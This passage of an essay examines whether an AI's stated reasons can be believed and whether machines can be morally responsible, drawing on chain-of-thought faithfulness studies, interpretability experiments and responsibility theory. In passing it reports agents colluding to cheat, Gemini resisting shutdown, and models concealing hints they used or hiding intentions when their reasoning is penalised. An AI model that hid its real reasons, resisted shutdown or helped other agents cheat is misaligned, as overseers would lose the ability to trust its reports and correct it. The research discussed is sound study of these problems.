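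METR did not investigate what in the agents' training produced the behaviour. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants future inquiries to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misconduct. That would explain what caused the agents to be disposed to help each other cheat, but even a complete causal explanation could leave open what any one agent was trying to achieve when it joined in.

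### Looking inside the machine

Engineers can also examine what happened between a system's inputs and its output. As a learned system processes a case, its internal units take on values that researchers call activations. A common method is to train a second, much simpler program, called a probe, to detect something from these values, such as whether a patient has refused treatment. If the probe succeeds, the information is present in the system, but the system may not have used it to reach its decision.

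To find out whether something a system represents affected its decision, researchers run the system on two cases that differ in one respect, copy some of the activations from one run into the other, and see whether the output changes. In the robot doctor's case, they could take the activations that seem to represent the demand for organs from a case in which nobody needed any, and insert them while the robot is deciding about John. If the robot then resuscitates him, but doesn't when they insert unrelated activations, organ demand made a difference. This is the guarantee test carried out inside the machine. It doesn't require adding a sentence to John's file, so it avoids some of the trouble that Ward and colleagues had with GPT-4.

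Anthropic researchers did something similar with a much simpler decision in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They asked a version of Claude for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and found that activity representing Texas occurred inside the model before it answered "Austin". When they replaced this with activity representing California, the model answered "Sacramento". The experiment shows that the model did not reach this particular answer merely by recalling a memorised link between Dallas and Austin.

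A decision about a dying patient is much more complicated. The Anthropic researchers said that their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The method also relies on people to label the internal activity. Activity that an engineer labels "demand for organs" might also respond to any mention of surgery, and swapping it would then remove more than one consideration. Systems can also compensate for interference. When researchers disabled the components that supplied a name in a sentence in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, others partly took over. An engineer who switches off one component and sees no change may therefore wrongly conclude that it played no part. Google DeepMind's interpretability team specialises in looking inside models, but its study of shutdown relied on Gemini's written reasoning and on changes to the model's instructions.

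Even a successful intervention shows only what caused the decision. The claim that the robot acted *for* the organs is easier to defend if the activity plays the role of a reason. It should change when the robot learns that the waiting list is wrong, have more influence when more lives are at stake, and stop favouring John's death when another donor appears. A sceptic might still deny that the robot had a reason, but an engineer who had established all this could predict what the robot would do for the next patient, which is much of what a hospital wants to know.

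### When there may be no finer answer

A rerun gives evidence about the original event, but it is a separate event and may turn out differently. Language models usually generate words partly at random, which is why Gemini could comply in 84% of runs and not in the other 16% with the same instructions. The researchers can explain why resistance was more common in one situation than in another, but the only difference between a run where Gemini resisted and the next, where it complied, may be the random numbers. Similarly, if the robot doctor withholds treatment in 840 of 1,000 simulations of John's case, engineers can explain what made that outcome likely, but perhaps not why it happened in the real case.

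A robot can also have more reasons than it needs for a decision. Suppose relieving John's pain were worth +15 to the robot instead of +4. Withholding would then lead by 35. It would still lead by 5 with the organs guaranteed and by 20 with pain relief guaranteed, so neither guarantee alone would save John. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner have a similar example, in which Louis plants a bomb that will kill both Rufus and Sibella, and either death alone would make it worthwhile to him. They handle this by guaranteeing both outcomes at once, and conclude that Louis intended both deaths. By the same test, the robot would have acted both to get the organs and to relieve John's pain. If the family asked which was its *real* reason, no further experiment would help, because each would have been enough without the other.

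The answer can also depend on how finely the investigator describes the case. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner apply their model to the "Loop" trolley case, where a man's body stops the trolley. If the model treats hitting him and his death as separate variables, the person who pulls the lever counts as intending to hit him but not to kill him. If it treats them as one variable, she counts as intending his death. They suggest that the single variable is appropriate if she could not even imagine hitting him without killing him.

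The robot doctor presents the same problem. The three patients could receive John's organs once his heart had stopped. If the model treats his heart stopping and his death as separate events, the robot intended only the first, but if it treats them as one event, the robot intended him to die. A defender of double effect would need to know which the robot intended, and the right model depends on whether the robot itself distinguished the two. Engineers could look for that distinction in its activations. But its training may not have required it to make the distinction, and if it never learned to, there is no fact about which of the two it intended.

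## Can the reasons a machine states be believed?

John's family cannot rerun his case a thousand times or examine the robot's activations, but they could ask the robot why it let him die. An answer would seem to meet Hu's communication condition, but it would help them only if it depends on the robot's actual reason.

### How far a statement should change your mind

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities in the light of evidence, shows how much an answer is worth. Call a reason "operative" if the robot acted on it. Then:

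posterior odds = prior odds × P(statement | reason operative) / P(statement | reason not operative)

The prior odds are the odds the family would give, before the robot speaks, that it acted on the reason it states. The posterior odds are the odds they should give afterwards. The fraction, called the likelihood ratio, is the probability of the statement if the robot acted on that reason, divided by the probability of the statement if it didn't.

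Suppose the family think the robot acted either out of mercy or to save money, and find the two equally likely. The robot tells them it wanted to spare John pain. If robots of this kind say so 90% of the time when they acted out of mercy and 30% of the time when they were saving money, the ratio of the two rates is 3, and the probability of mercy rises from 50% to 75%. If they say so 90% of the time in either case, the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 50%, though the statement may still be true.

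Ordinary training could easily produce a robot like the car dealer. Developers often train language models on people's ratings of their answers, and a family would presumably rate an answer about pain above one about the budget, whatever the robot's actual reason. Training a model's written reasoning to look better may also backfire. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, warn that penalising particular content in the reasoning pressures a model to hide bad intentions without changing its behaviour.

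The family would have better grounds for believing an embarrassing answer. A robot trained to reassure people would seldom say it had been saving money if that were false.

### Experiments with planted hints

To measure the likelihood ratio, researchers need to know the real reason for a model's answer without relying on the reason it states. They can find this out with counterfactual tests, and one of the simplest is to supply a reason themselves. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint presumably caused the switch, and the researchers can check whether the model mentions it.

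Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, recounts how Miles Turpin and colleagues biased models' prompts in 2023, for example by attributing a suggested answer to an expert. The models' answers shifted towards the suggestion, but their step-by-step explanations did not mention it. These models had no special training in reasoning, whereas developers train later "reasoning models" to write out long chains of thought before answering. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mention such cues significantly more often than other models do, even after allowing for false positives. But *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes cases in which reasoning models wrote that they saw no hints in a question while using one to answer it.

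The best-known figures come from "Reasoning models don't always say what they think", a 2025 paper by Anthropic researchers, who added six types of hint to questions from two standard knowledge tests. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned a hint that had changed its answer only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that disclosed it, so a reader could not treat detail as a sign of honesty.

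At these rates, Claude's failure to mention a hint is only weak evidence that it didn't use the hint. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that a hint changed Claude's answer, and its reasoning doesn't mention the hint. The probability of this omission is 75% if Claude used the hint and 100% if it didn't, assuming Claude never mentions hints it hasn't used. The odds that the hint changed the answer therefore fall from 1:1 to 0.75:1, which lowers the probability from 50% to about 43%.

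The same calculation with other disclosure rates gives the following results. The last two rates come from Young's own experiment.

| Model | Disclosure rate | Suspicion left after silence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025 experiment) | 39% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (Young) | 74.8% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale (Young) | 89.9% | 9% |

The assumption that the model never mentions an unused hint also matters. If Claude mentioned unused hints 10% of the time, silence would leave your suspicion that it had used the hint at about 45%. A mention would no longer prove that it had used the hint and would raise your suspicion only to about 71%.

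Training can make disclosure even rarer. The Anthropic researchers also trained models in settings that rewarded exploiting a hint. The models learned to exploit the hints but disclosed this less than 2% of the time. At that rate, a reader could infer almost nothing from a model's failure to mention a hint.

### What changes the disclosure rate

Young tested twelve reasoning models that anyone can download and run. He put 498 questions to each, first without a hint and then with each of six hints. The models switched to the hinted option in 10,276 cases. Another AI model, Claude Sonnet 4, classified the reasoning as acknowledging the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

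DeepSeek-R1's rate nearly doubled in the new experiment, so the higher rates don't show that models have simply become more candid since 2025. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed, and that his judge defined acknowledgment more broadly. The choice of judge also made a large difference. A second method, which searched the same answers for keywords and passed doubtful cases to a panel of three models, gave an overall rate of 82.6%. A disclosure rate therefore depends on the hint and the judge as well as the model, so a hospital couldn't assume that a published figure applied to its robot.

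Models were most likely to acknowledge a hint presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key (79.4%) and least likely to acknowledge one presented as their own answer from an earlier conversation (35.5%). They acknowledged a hint that cited a Stanford professor a little over half the time. Young also mentions an experiment by Cornish and Rogers on logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 reported 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. So the reasons models leave out do not seem to be mainly the ones that would look worst. Models may leave out an influence because nothing marks it as worth mentioning, as a doctor might not mention a colleague's opinion offered over lunch. However, Young's hint about the answer key also included an explicit instruction to use the information, which may have made models more likely to mention it.

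John's family might never see the chain of thought. Using a rough keyword count, Young found that acknowledgments of the hint appeared in about 87.5% of models' chains of thought but only about 28.6% of their final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young interprets this as models suppressing the acknowledgment. A simpler explanation may be that final answers are short and the models were asked only for a choice. Either way, someone who read only GPT-OSS's final answers could infer nothing from the missing acknowledgment.

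Planted hints are also a limited substitute for a robot's reasons. A sentence about a Stanford professor comes from outside the model, whereas the robot doctor's concern about pain or money would come from its training. Newer models follow misleading hints less often, which leaves researchers with fewer cases to study. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) call this the "vanishing signal problem" in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, it wrote that it had no viable dedicated test of whether the model's reasoning was faithful.

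### Does the explanation predict the next decision?

Mayne and colleagues test explanations without planting anything. If a robot says it withheld treatment because of the patient's pain, a listener should be able to predict that it will treat a similar patient who is not in pain. So they had a model make a decision and explain it. They then asked other models to predict its decision in a slightly different case, once without the explanation and once with it. They call their measure normalised simulatability gain:

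NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictors are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 80% with it, they have gained 10 points out of a possible 30, and the NSG is 33%. A perfect explanation would score 100%, a useless one 0%, and a misleading one below 0%.

Researchers tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases. The models had to judge, for example, whether a patient has heart disease or an employee is about to resign. Every model's explanations helped on average, with scores from 11% to 37%. Explanations from these models are therefore evidence, though weak.

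John's family faces two problems that the average doesn't show. Explanations helped least with moral dilemmas, where the score was only 6%, compared with 42.8% for diagnosing diabetes. Also, between 5% and 15% of each model's explanations misled all five predictors. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that since the numbers were equal, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved. It chose the option that killed the men both times, though its explanation had not mentioned sex. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similarly misleading explanation in the same dilemma.

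Mayne and colleagues also tested whether a model explains itself better than an outsider could, by replacing its explanation with one from a different model that had made the same decision. The original explanations were consistently more useful, even when the outsider was a stronger model, which the researchers take as evidence that models have privileged knowledge of themselves. But the advantage was small. GPT-5 models scored 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with outsiders', and the gap was narrower for the other four model families. Roughly nine-tenths of the benefit was available from a model with no access to the decision-maker. If the robot doctor were similar, any well-informed observer might have guessed most of what the family learned from its explanation.

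It is unclear whether larger models will explain themselves better. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to edit a question so that their answer would change, and larger models were much more likely to succeed. Mayne and colleagues found a similar trend among small models but none among the leading commercial ones, and Young found almost no relationship between size and disclosure. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model, was harder to monitor than that of its predecessors.

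### Training models to report what moves them

A model's reports can be more accurate than the hint experiments suggest. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) taught OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose on behalf of 100 imaginary characters. The researchers gave each character random weights for five features. For Macbeth, who was choosing a flat, these included ceiling height and floor area. The models saw only examples of the characters' choices, not the weights. Because the weights were random, Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones, so the models could not use common sense to guess his preferences.

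The researchers then asked the models how much weight they gave each feature and compared the answers with the weights inferred from their choices. The correlation was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. For copies that had not been trained on Macbeth and the other characters, the correlations were only 0.10 and −0.01. When the researchers trained the models on examples of correct reports for half the characters, the correlations for the other half rose to 0.74 and 0.75. This training also improved the models' reports about weights that the researchers had not taught them.

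A list of weights like this would tell John's family more than a single reason would, since the robot may have weighed pain, organs and money together. But even at a correlation of 0.75, the reported weights account for only a little over half of the variation in the real ones. The models were also describing how they made a whole class of decisions, which could differ from how they made a particular one. And Plunkett and colleagues do not claim to know that the models introspected. Training a model to make the choices Macbeth would make may also train it to describe Macbeth correctly, without any introspection.

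Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tests more directly whether a model's report depends on its internal state. He calls this "grounding", meaning that if the internal state had been different, the description would have been different too. A language model that says it is a language model is accurate, but it may be repeating what it learned in training without examining anything. In the formula, a report without grounding has a likelihood ratio of 1.

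Lindsey recorded the activations that a concept, such as text in capital letters, produces. He added them to a Claude model's activations during an unrelated conversation, then asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. In one case, Claude Opus 4.1 said it did and connected the thought with loudness or shouting, before it had written anything from which it could have worked this out. With the best settings, Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed and named the concept about 20% of the time. They almost never reported an injected thought when there was none, according to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026).

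These figures resemble those for hints. A model's report of an injected thought is strong evidence that there was one, but if the model reports nothing, a 50% suspicion should fall only to about 44%. Training helps here too. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* cites an experiment by Rivera and Africa in which it raised detection to as much as 95.5%, still without false alarms. But noticing an injected concept is a narrow skill, and Lindsey calls the general ability "highly unreliable". He also warns that models may embellish the rest of what they say about an injected thought.

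In another experiment, he made a model's reply begin with an irrelevant word, "bread", and asked whether it had meant to say it. The model said it was an accident. But when he inserted the concept of bread into its activations from before the reply, it accepted the word as intended. Its answer therefore depended on some trace of its earlier state, not only on the words it had written. A robot that could check its earlier state in this way might be able to tell the family whether it had meant to withhold treatment. But anyone who tampered with the trace could make it claim a decision it had never made.

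### Which reasons are available to report?

A robot can report only what its internal workings make available. Anthropic researchers investigated this in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), mainly using Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each word in the model's vocabulary, they found the pattern of activity that tends to make the model say that word, immediately or later. They told the model to think of a sport and saw the pattern for "soccer" before it answered. When they replaced this pattern with the one for "rugby", the model said "rugby".

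The researchers then divided the model's representation of a concept into a reportable part, made up of such patterns, and a remainder. The reportable part was only about 6% or 7% of the representation by their measure. Yet swapping it alone brought the new concept into the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder by the same amount. When they also stopped the concept from re-entering the reportable part, swapping the remainder had no effect on the answer.

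The remainder can still affect what the model does. When the researchers asked the model to continue a passage about past events, it used the past tense correctly, but the word "past" was not among the concepts it was ready to report. When they asked it when the events took place, the word appeared among those concepts. If the hospital's budget influenced the robot doctor the way the passage's tense influenced the continuation, the robot could sincerely deny that money had played any part.

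A decision reached by several steps of reasoning may be easier to report. When the reportable part was suppressed, the model could still speak fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning, which suggests that such reasoning normally uses concepts the model could put into words. But the model does not always state them. In safety tests, concepts such as "leverage" and "manipulation" appeared in the reportable part but not in the model's output.

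In such cases the model has the relevant concept but needs an incentive to disclose it. OpenAI researchers tried to supply one in 2025 by training models to confess. As *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes it, the model first answers and then writes a separate confession. The researchers rewarded the confession for honesty, separately from the answer, so admitting to a shortcut did not reduce the model's reward for the task. The trained models rarely failed to confess misbehaviour. In related work, models trained only to admit factual mistakes also became more likely to admit hidden objectives.

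A listener who wants to use a confession in the formula also needs to know how often models confess to things they did not do. Training a model to confess what it did is easier than training it to confess why, because a checker can compare "I ignored the instruction to run the tests" with the record and reward the statement if it is true. But the checker would already have to know why the robot doctor let John die before rewarding it for honestly admitting that it did so to save money. Developers could get around this by giving practice robots known weights, as Plunkett and colleagues did, and hoping that the honesty carried over to decisions nobody could check.

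### People do this too

A human doctor might not know why she let John die either. The psychologists Nisbett and Wilson (1977) reviewed evidence that people are sometimes unaware of what influenced them, and concluded in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people may have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes. In one of their studies, shoppers chose among four identical pairs of stockings and strongly favoured the pair on the right. None gave its position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered. Similarly, a machine can be influenced by a planted hint and deny it.

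The psychologists argue that people answer such questions by asking themselves what would plausibly have caused their choice. An observer could do the same, just as one language model can write a fairly useful explanation of another's decision. Critics have replied that some of the studies used inappropriate statistics and that people sometimes have access to the causes of their judgments. They think it is more useful to ask when people have this access than whether they have it.

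In experiments on "choice blindness", researchers show participants two photographs of faces and ask which is more attractive. They then hand over the chosen photograph and ask for the reasons. In some trials, the experimenter secretly swaps the photographs, so participants receive the face they rejected. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* reports that participants in the first such study pointed out the swap in only 13% of trials. In most of the others, they gave reasons for choosing the face they had rejected. The paper also reports evidence, including measurements of pupil size, that people may detect a swap without saying so.

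A listener could not easily have told that the participants were defending choices they had not made. According to *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, researchers compared the reasons people gave for real and swapped choices on features such as certainty, detail and emotion, and found no significant difference. If there is none, a confident, detailed account of why someone liked a face has a likelihood ratio of about 1 as evidence that they chose it. A participant's failure to object is also weak evidence that no swap took place. It should lower a 50% suspicion of a swap only to about 47%, a smaller drop than for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its hints. But choosing between two strangers' faces matters little. A doctor who had thought for an hour about whether to resuscitate John would probably notice if a colleague credited her with the opposite decision.

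### Is it fair to ask more of machines?

If people's explanations are this unreliable, it may seem unfair to reject a robot's. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), John Zerilli and colleagues argue that critics hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard, possibly because they overestimate how transparent people are. The psychologist Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues similarly think people worry about algorithms because they wrongly believe they understand how humans decide, as Emma Young (2022) reports in *The Psychologist*. This could explain the double standard, but the standard might still be justified.

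In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill sets out Zerilli and colleagues' argument in two premises. The first is that opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers. The second is that if they are, the concern that opaque AI should be more transparent is mistaken.

The experiments give the first premise some support. People's explanations miss hidden influences, as models' do, and investigators can rerun a model's decision or swap one concept for another, which they cannot do with a doctor. But we know much more about a doctor before she says anything. We know roughly what people want and fear, and John's family could ask her colleagues what she is like. They would therefore start with better prior odds and rely less on her statement. With a robot, they may have little evidence besides its statement.

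The second premise is weaker. If doctors and robots are equally opaque, we could ask more of both. Hospitals already ask doctors to record their reasons and obtain second opinions, partly because a doctor's memory of why she did something is unreliable. The comparison does matter to a hospital choosing between the two, since it would gain no transparency by replacing a robot with an equally opaque doctor.

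Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, defend a stricter standard for algorithms, at least in certain situations. One reason for such a standard is scale. A doctor who deceives herself about why she withholds treatment affects her own patients, but a manufacturer may install the same robot in hundreds of hospitals, where every copy will share its hidden reason. Another is that algorithms may be able to meet it. Nobody can redesign a doctor so that her reports depend more closely on her reasons, but Plunkett and colleagues improved their models' reports with a little training.

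The philosopher Uwe Peters thinks that the comparison with humans overlooks how people often regulate their later conduct to fit the reasons they have given. If a doctor tells a family that she withheld treatment to spare a patient pain, she has given them, her colleagues and herself a standard to hold her to, and she may pay more attention to pain from then on. Her statement can therefore help people predict what she will do, even if it was partly invented. Peters argues that systems for explaining AI decisions lack this self-regulation, and that people who expect it may be misled.

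The choice-blindness experiments fit his account of people surprisingly well. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* mentions studies in which participants' preferences, and even their political attitudes, shifted towards the choices they had been tricked into defending. GPT-5.2 fits his account of machines, since it stated a principle of not taking active measures and then swerved. But the test gave it no chance to be consistent, because it faced the second dilemma without any record of what it had said about the first. A robot that kept a record of its explanations and consulted it before each decision might be more consistent.

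Developers can also create the connection through training. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the researchers trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour also improved when nobody interrupted it, although they had not trained that behaviour directly. Most of the improvement disappeared when they removed the concepts the training had implanted. So what a model is disposed to say can affect what it does, although here the researchers chose the principles and the model did not commit itself to them.

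Self-regulation of this kind makes a stated reason a better guide to later decisions than to the one it was meant to explain. If John's doctor, human or robot, says it acted to spare him pain and then treats its next hundred patients accordingly, those patients' families can rely on what it said, but John's family still will not know whether the doctor had that reason when John died.

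## Must a wrongdoer be able to answer for the act?

Suppose engineers had rerun John's case until nobody doubted that the robot let him die to get his organs. If communication matters only as evidence of a wrong, as in Hu's argument, the robot's silence would no longer matter. But many philosophers think that part of being responsible for something is being able to answer for it to others. On that view, the robot might not be responsible for John's death even if the engineers knew exactly why it let him die.

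### What a silent machine would lack

David Shoemaker distinguishes three kinds of responsibility in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011) and develops the distinction in his book *Responsibility From the Margins* (2015). An act is attributable to someone if it expresses her character, and people respond with admiration or disdain. She is answerable for it if it reflects her judgment about which reasons were better, and people respond with approval or disapproval. She is accountable for it if it shows how much regard she has for others, and people respond with gratitude or anger.

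Matthew Talbert (2016), in a review of *Responsibility from the Margins*, explains how someone can be responsible in one sense but not in another. On Shoemaker's view, a psychopath can deserve disdain for his cruelty, but he is not fully answerable, because he has great difficulty seeing other people's interests as reasons. He is not accountable either, because he lacks empathy. A woman with a mild intellectual disability may have judgment too poor for us to criticise her for it, but we can still expect her to feel what she has done to somebody.

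None of Shoemaker's three kinds of responsibility strictly requires speech. A robot doctor that always ranks organs above patients' wishes has something like a character, though for Shoemaker that would also depend on whether it cares about anything. To be answerable, it must have been able to see John's wishes as a reason to resuscitate him, which it could do without telling anyone. Accountability requires more communication, because Shoemaker thinks that when we are angry at a wrongdoer, we demand that he acknowledge what he has done. He must be able to understand that demand and meet it. So a robot that could not speak, but heard the family's anger and came to see John's death as they did, would be closer to accountability than one that spoke fluently but understood nothing of their anger.

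Angela Smith (2012), in an article also called *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, replies that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility. In one of Shoemaker's examples, George gives his wife Martha carnations, her least favourite flowers, every anniversary, and she is quietly disappointed. In another, she discovers that he is having several affairs and swings a golf club at him. Shoemaker thinks Martha holds George answerable in the first case and accountable in the second. Smith points out that if Martha lost her temper about the carnations one year, nothing about George would have changed. Smith thinks he is answerable in both cases but has behaved much worse in the second.

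If Smith is right, a machine that is not answerable is not responsible in any sense. By her test, a person is answerable for something if it reflects their judgment about reasons, so that it makes sense in principle to ask them to justify it. "Why are you so short?" can only be a request for a cause. Whether or not the robot can speak, "Why did you let John die?" is a request for a justification if its decision reflected a judgment about what mattered, and a request for a cause if it did not.

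In *Conversation and Responsibility*, Michael McKenna compares holding someone responsible to having a conversation. An act's meaning depends on the moral quality of the will behind it. People who resent the act are replying to that meaning, and the agent can then apologise, justify herself or offer an excuse. In John's case, the robot's refusal to treat him would be the opening remark and his family's anger would be the reply. A silent robot could not continue the conversation, and if it had no attitude to John, its refusal would not have started one.

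McKenna does not think the conversation has to take place, however. Michael Zimmerman's *Moral Responsibility and the Moral Community* (2016) discusses McKenna's example of Robinson Crusoe, who mercilessly beats his dog on a desert island. Crusoe is surely to blame, though nobody is there to blame him. McKenna explains this by saying that Crusoe carries the moral community of his earlier life in his head. Zimmerman objects that someone who had developed the same capacities without ever belonging to a community would be just as blameworthy. A robot trained on human writing might resemble Crusoe in having absorbed many moral arguments, but Crusoe had also lived among people who expected him to act on them.

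The legal philosopher Antony Duff applies a similar idea to criminal courts. In *Trials and Punishments* (1986) and *Answering for Crime* (2007), he describes a trial as a political community calling one of its members to answer a charge of wrongdoing. If the prosecution proves that a defendant stabbed a man, she has to answer for it, perhaps by claiming that he was attacking her. If she has no adequate answer, the court condemns what she did, addressing both her and the public. A defendant who chooses to say nothing can still have such a trial, because she understands the charge and has declined to answer it. A court could reach accurate findings about a silent robot by listening to engineers, but the robot could not plead, offer a defence or understand the verdict as a criticism of what it had done.

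### People who cannot answer

A man who has never been able to speak can commit theft, and his muteness is no excuse. If a nurse poisoned a patient on Monday and had a stroke on Tuesday that left her unable to speak or write, the stroke would not excuse her either. In Zimmerman's more extreme case, Martha commits murder on Monday and by Tuesday is insane or in a coma. It would be odd to reprimand her on Wednesday, but it would also be odd to conclude that she is not responsible for the murder.

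Zimmerman thinks that whether she deserves blame depends on her alone and not on whether anyone can confront her. Saying that she was responsible until Tuesday and then stopped does not cover the case in which she falls into the coma immediately after the killing, before anyone has time to reprimand her. She could also have killed everyone else on Earth. Zimmerman thinks it would be "grotesque" to conclude that she had therefore escaped responsibility.

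Smith could agree that Martha is responsible, since she requires only that a demand for justification make sense in principle. The case is harder for anyone who thinks blame must aim at a response. Talbert notes that people are angry with the dead, who cannot acknowledge anything, and with committed mafiosi, who almost certainly will not acknowledge what they did. He suggests that one kind of moral anger does not depend on making the wrongdoer understand.

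Courts are more reluctant to proceed against someone who has lost the ability to answer. In England and Wales, a criminal trial stops if the judge finds the defendant unfit to plead. The test comes from *R v Pritchard* (1836), whose defendant was deaf and could not speak. He could read and write, so being unable to speak did not by itself make him unfit. The jury also had to consider whether he could follow the proceedings well enough to defend himself.

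If a defendant is unfit to stand trial, a jury now decides only whether he did the act. In *R v Antoine* (2000), the House of Lords held that the jury should not consider whether he had the state of mind that the offence requires, though it may consider objective evidence of an accident or self-defence. If the jury finds that he did the act, the court can send him to hospital but cannot convict or punish him. A court could hold a similar hearing about a robot that cannot give its reasons. It could find that the robot had let John die against his wishes, and leave open whether the robot was guilty of anything.

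One practical reason not to convict unfit defendants is that a man who cannot instruct a lawyer may have a defence that nobody discovers. This resembles Hu's concern about evidence. But an English court will not convict an unfit defendant even if a camera recorded the whole crime. The law may prefer a rule without exceptions, but Duff has a better explanation. If a trial calls someone to answer, a court that tried a man who could not understand the charge would be following the procedure without achieving its purpose.

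Punishment raises the same problem. Vernon Madison killed a police officer in Alabama in 1985. While he was on death row, strokes left him with dementia, and his lawyers said he could not remember the killing. In *Madison v. Alabama* (2019), the US Supreme Court held that a state may execute a prisoner who has forgotten his crime, but not one who cannot rationally understand why the state wants to execute him. Nobody suggested that the strokes had made Madison less responsible for the killing. A person can therefore remain responsible for an act after losing the ability to answer for it, even if the state loses the right to try or punish them.

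Neither an infant who pushes his sister over nor a dog that bites her could have answered for the act at the time. According to Talbert, Shoemaker thinks that animals and very young children may not even have characters that we could admire or disdain. Unlike the dog, the infant will one day be able to explain such behaviour, perhaps as jealousy, but nobody will then hold him responsible for the push. This fits the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's rough definition, on which a person is responsible for behaviour that arises in the right way from capacities she has and has exercised.

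After John's death, a hospital could delete its robot's program. A court would then have nothing to try, but the robot's responsibility would remain if it had understood what it was doing to John. The hospital could instead add a language system that let the robot discuss the case thoughtfully, but this would not make the robot responsible if it had understood nothing when it acted.

The idea that a wrongdoer must be able to answer is therefore more convincing for trials than for wrongdoing. To be responsible, an agent must have understood enough when it acted, and its ability to communicate is only one sign of that. To stand Duff's kind of trial, it must also be able to answer in court. Hu proposed her condition for criminal liability, where the requirement to answer in court applies, so a robot that failed her condition might still have wronged John.

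### Would good reasons be enough?

Giving good reasons for an act does not make anyone responsible for it. A barrister may defend what her client did much better than he could, but he is still the one who did it. If the robot doctor could talk, it might explain why it let John die, listen to his family's objections, admit that it gave his wishes too little weight and apologise. This may look like everything a responsible agent could do, but for the robot to be responsible, the reasons it gave would at least have to be the ones it acted on.

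In his Gradient article on punishing autonomous robots, Zac Cogley thinks that future robots could be responsible within the area they are trained for. People are unpredictable, so a robot that works among them cannot rely on fixed rules and will have to learn from moral criticism, as people do. Cogley calls the mechanism for this learning "machine guilt". The robot must represent that it acted wrongly and how serious the wrong was, and these representations must change its later behaviour, but it does not have to feel anything.

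Cogley argues that someone deserves blame if blaming them can serve the functions of blame. One function is to judge an act wrong, and another is to get the wrongdoer to acknowledge this. Blaming a robot would serve both if the robot had done something wrong, registered the criticism and told its critics that it was changing.

But machine guilt, like the merits and demerits that Gless and colleagues imagined, may be too easy to build. Even a chess program learns from its mistakes, so Cogley needs to distinguish representing a wrong from representing an error. Perhaps a robot that represented a wrong could say what was wrong with its act and recognise the same wrong in an unfamiliar situation. It should also be able to reject an unfair accusation. A robot that apologised whenever anyone complained would not be answering for its acts, because it would apologise whatever it had done.

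In *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, Dane Leigh Gogoshin (2021) argues that people require less of each other than philosophers suppose. They cannot see each other's motives, seldom ask about them unless something has gone wrong, and often get a rationalisation when they do. Praise and blame can directly influence only behaviour. In one of her examples, a man breaks a promise to help a friend move house because he wants to watch the end of a match. The man may keep his next promise to avoid his friend's resentment. But that resentment is not why breaking the promise was wrong, so he could learn to keep promises without caring about the reason for keeping them. Gogoshin concludes that the capacity to follow moral rules reliably is enough for responsibility, and that a robot could have it. Such a robot would not need to give reasons, so her argument would include silent robots that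 Hu's condition excludes.

However, people may care about motives even though they can see only behaviour, just as a doctor who can see only symptoms cares about the disease. In experiments by Malle and colleagues, participants who knew that an act was intentional mostly wanted to know why the person did it. Awkwardly, Gogoshin's view would also excuse many hardened criminals, because she holds that adults who consistently break moral rules lack the capacity that makes people responsible. On her view, a robot that had always followed the rules would be responsible when it broke one, but people would then be most inclined to suspect a malfunction. Gogoshin does not claim that robots have the deeper kind of responsibility that comes from acting for moral reasons.

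A machine might also be responsible in only one of Shoemaker's senses. In *Artificial Moral Responsibility*, Daniel Tigard (2021) uses theories of this kind to show how people might hold AI systems responsible. As Gogoshin describes his view, a robot with no regard for others could still be answerable for its judgments. We could then disapprove of the robot doctor's decision without being angry with the robot. But the proposal depends on distinguishing the three kinds of responsibility, and Talbert (2018), in *Judgmental Alternatives, Empathy, and Moral Responsibility*, doubts that Shoemaker has adequately justified the capacities that separate them.

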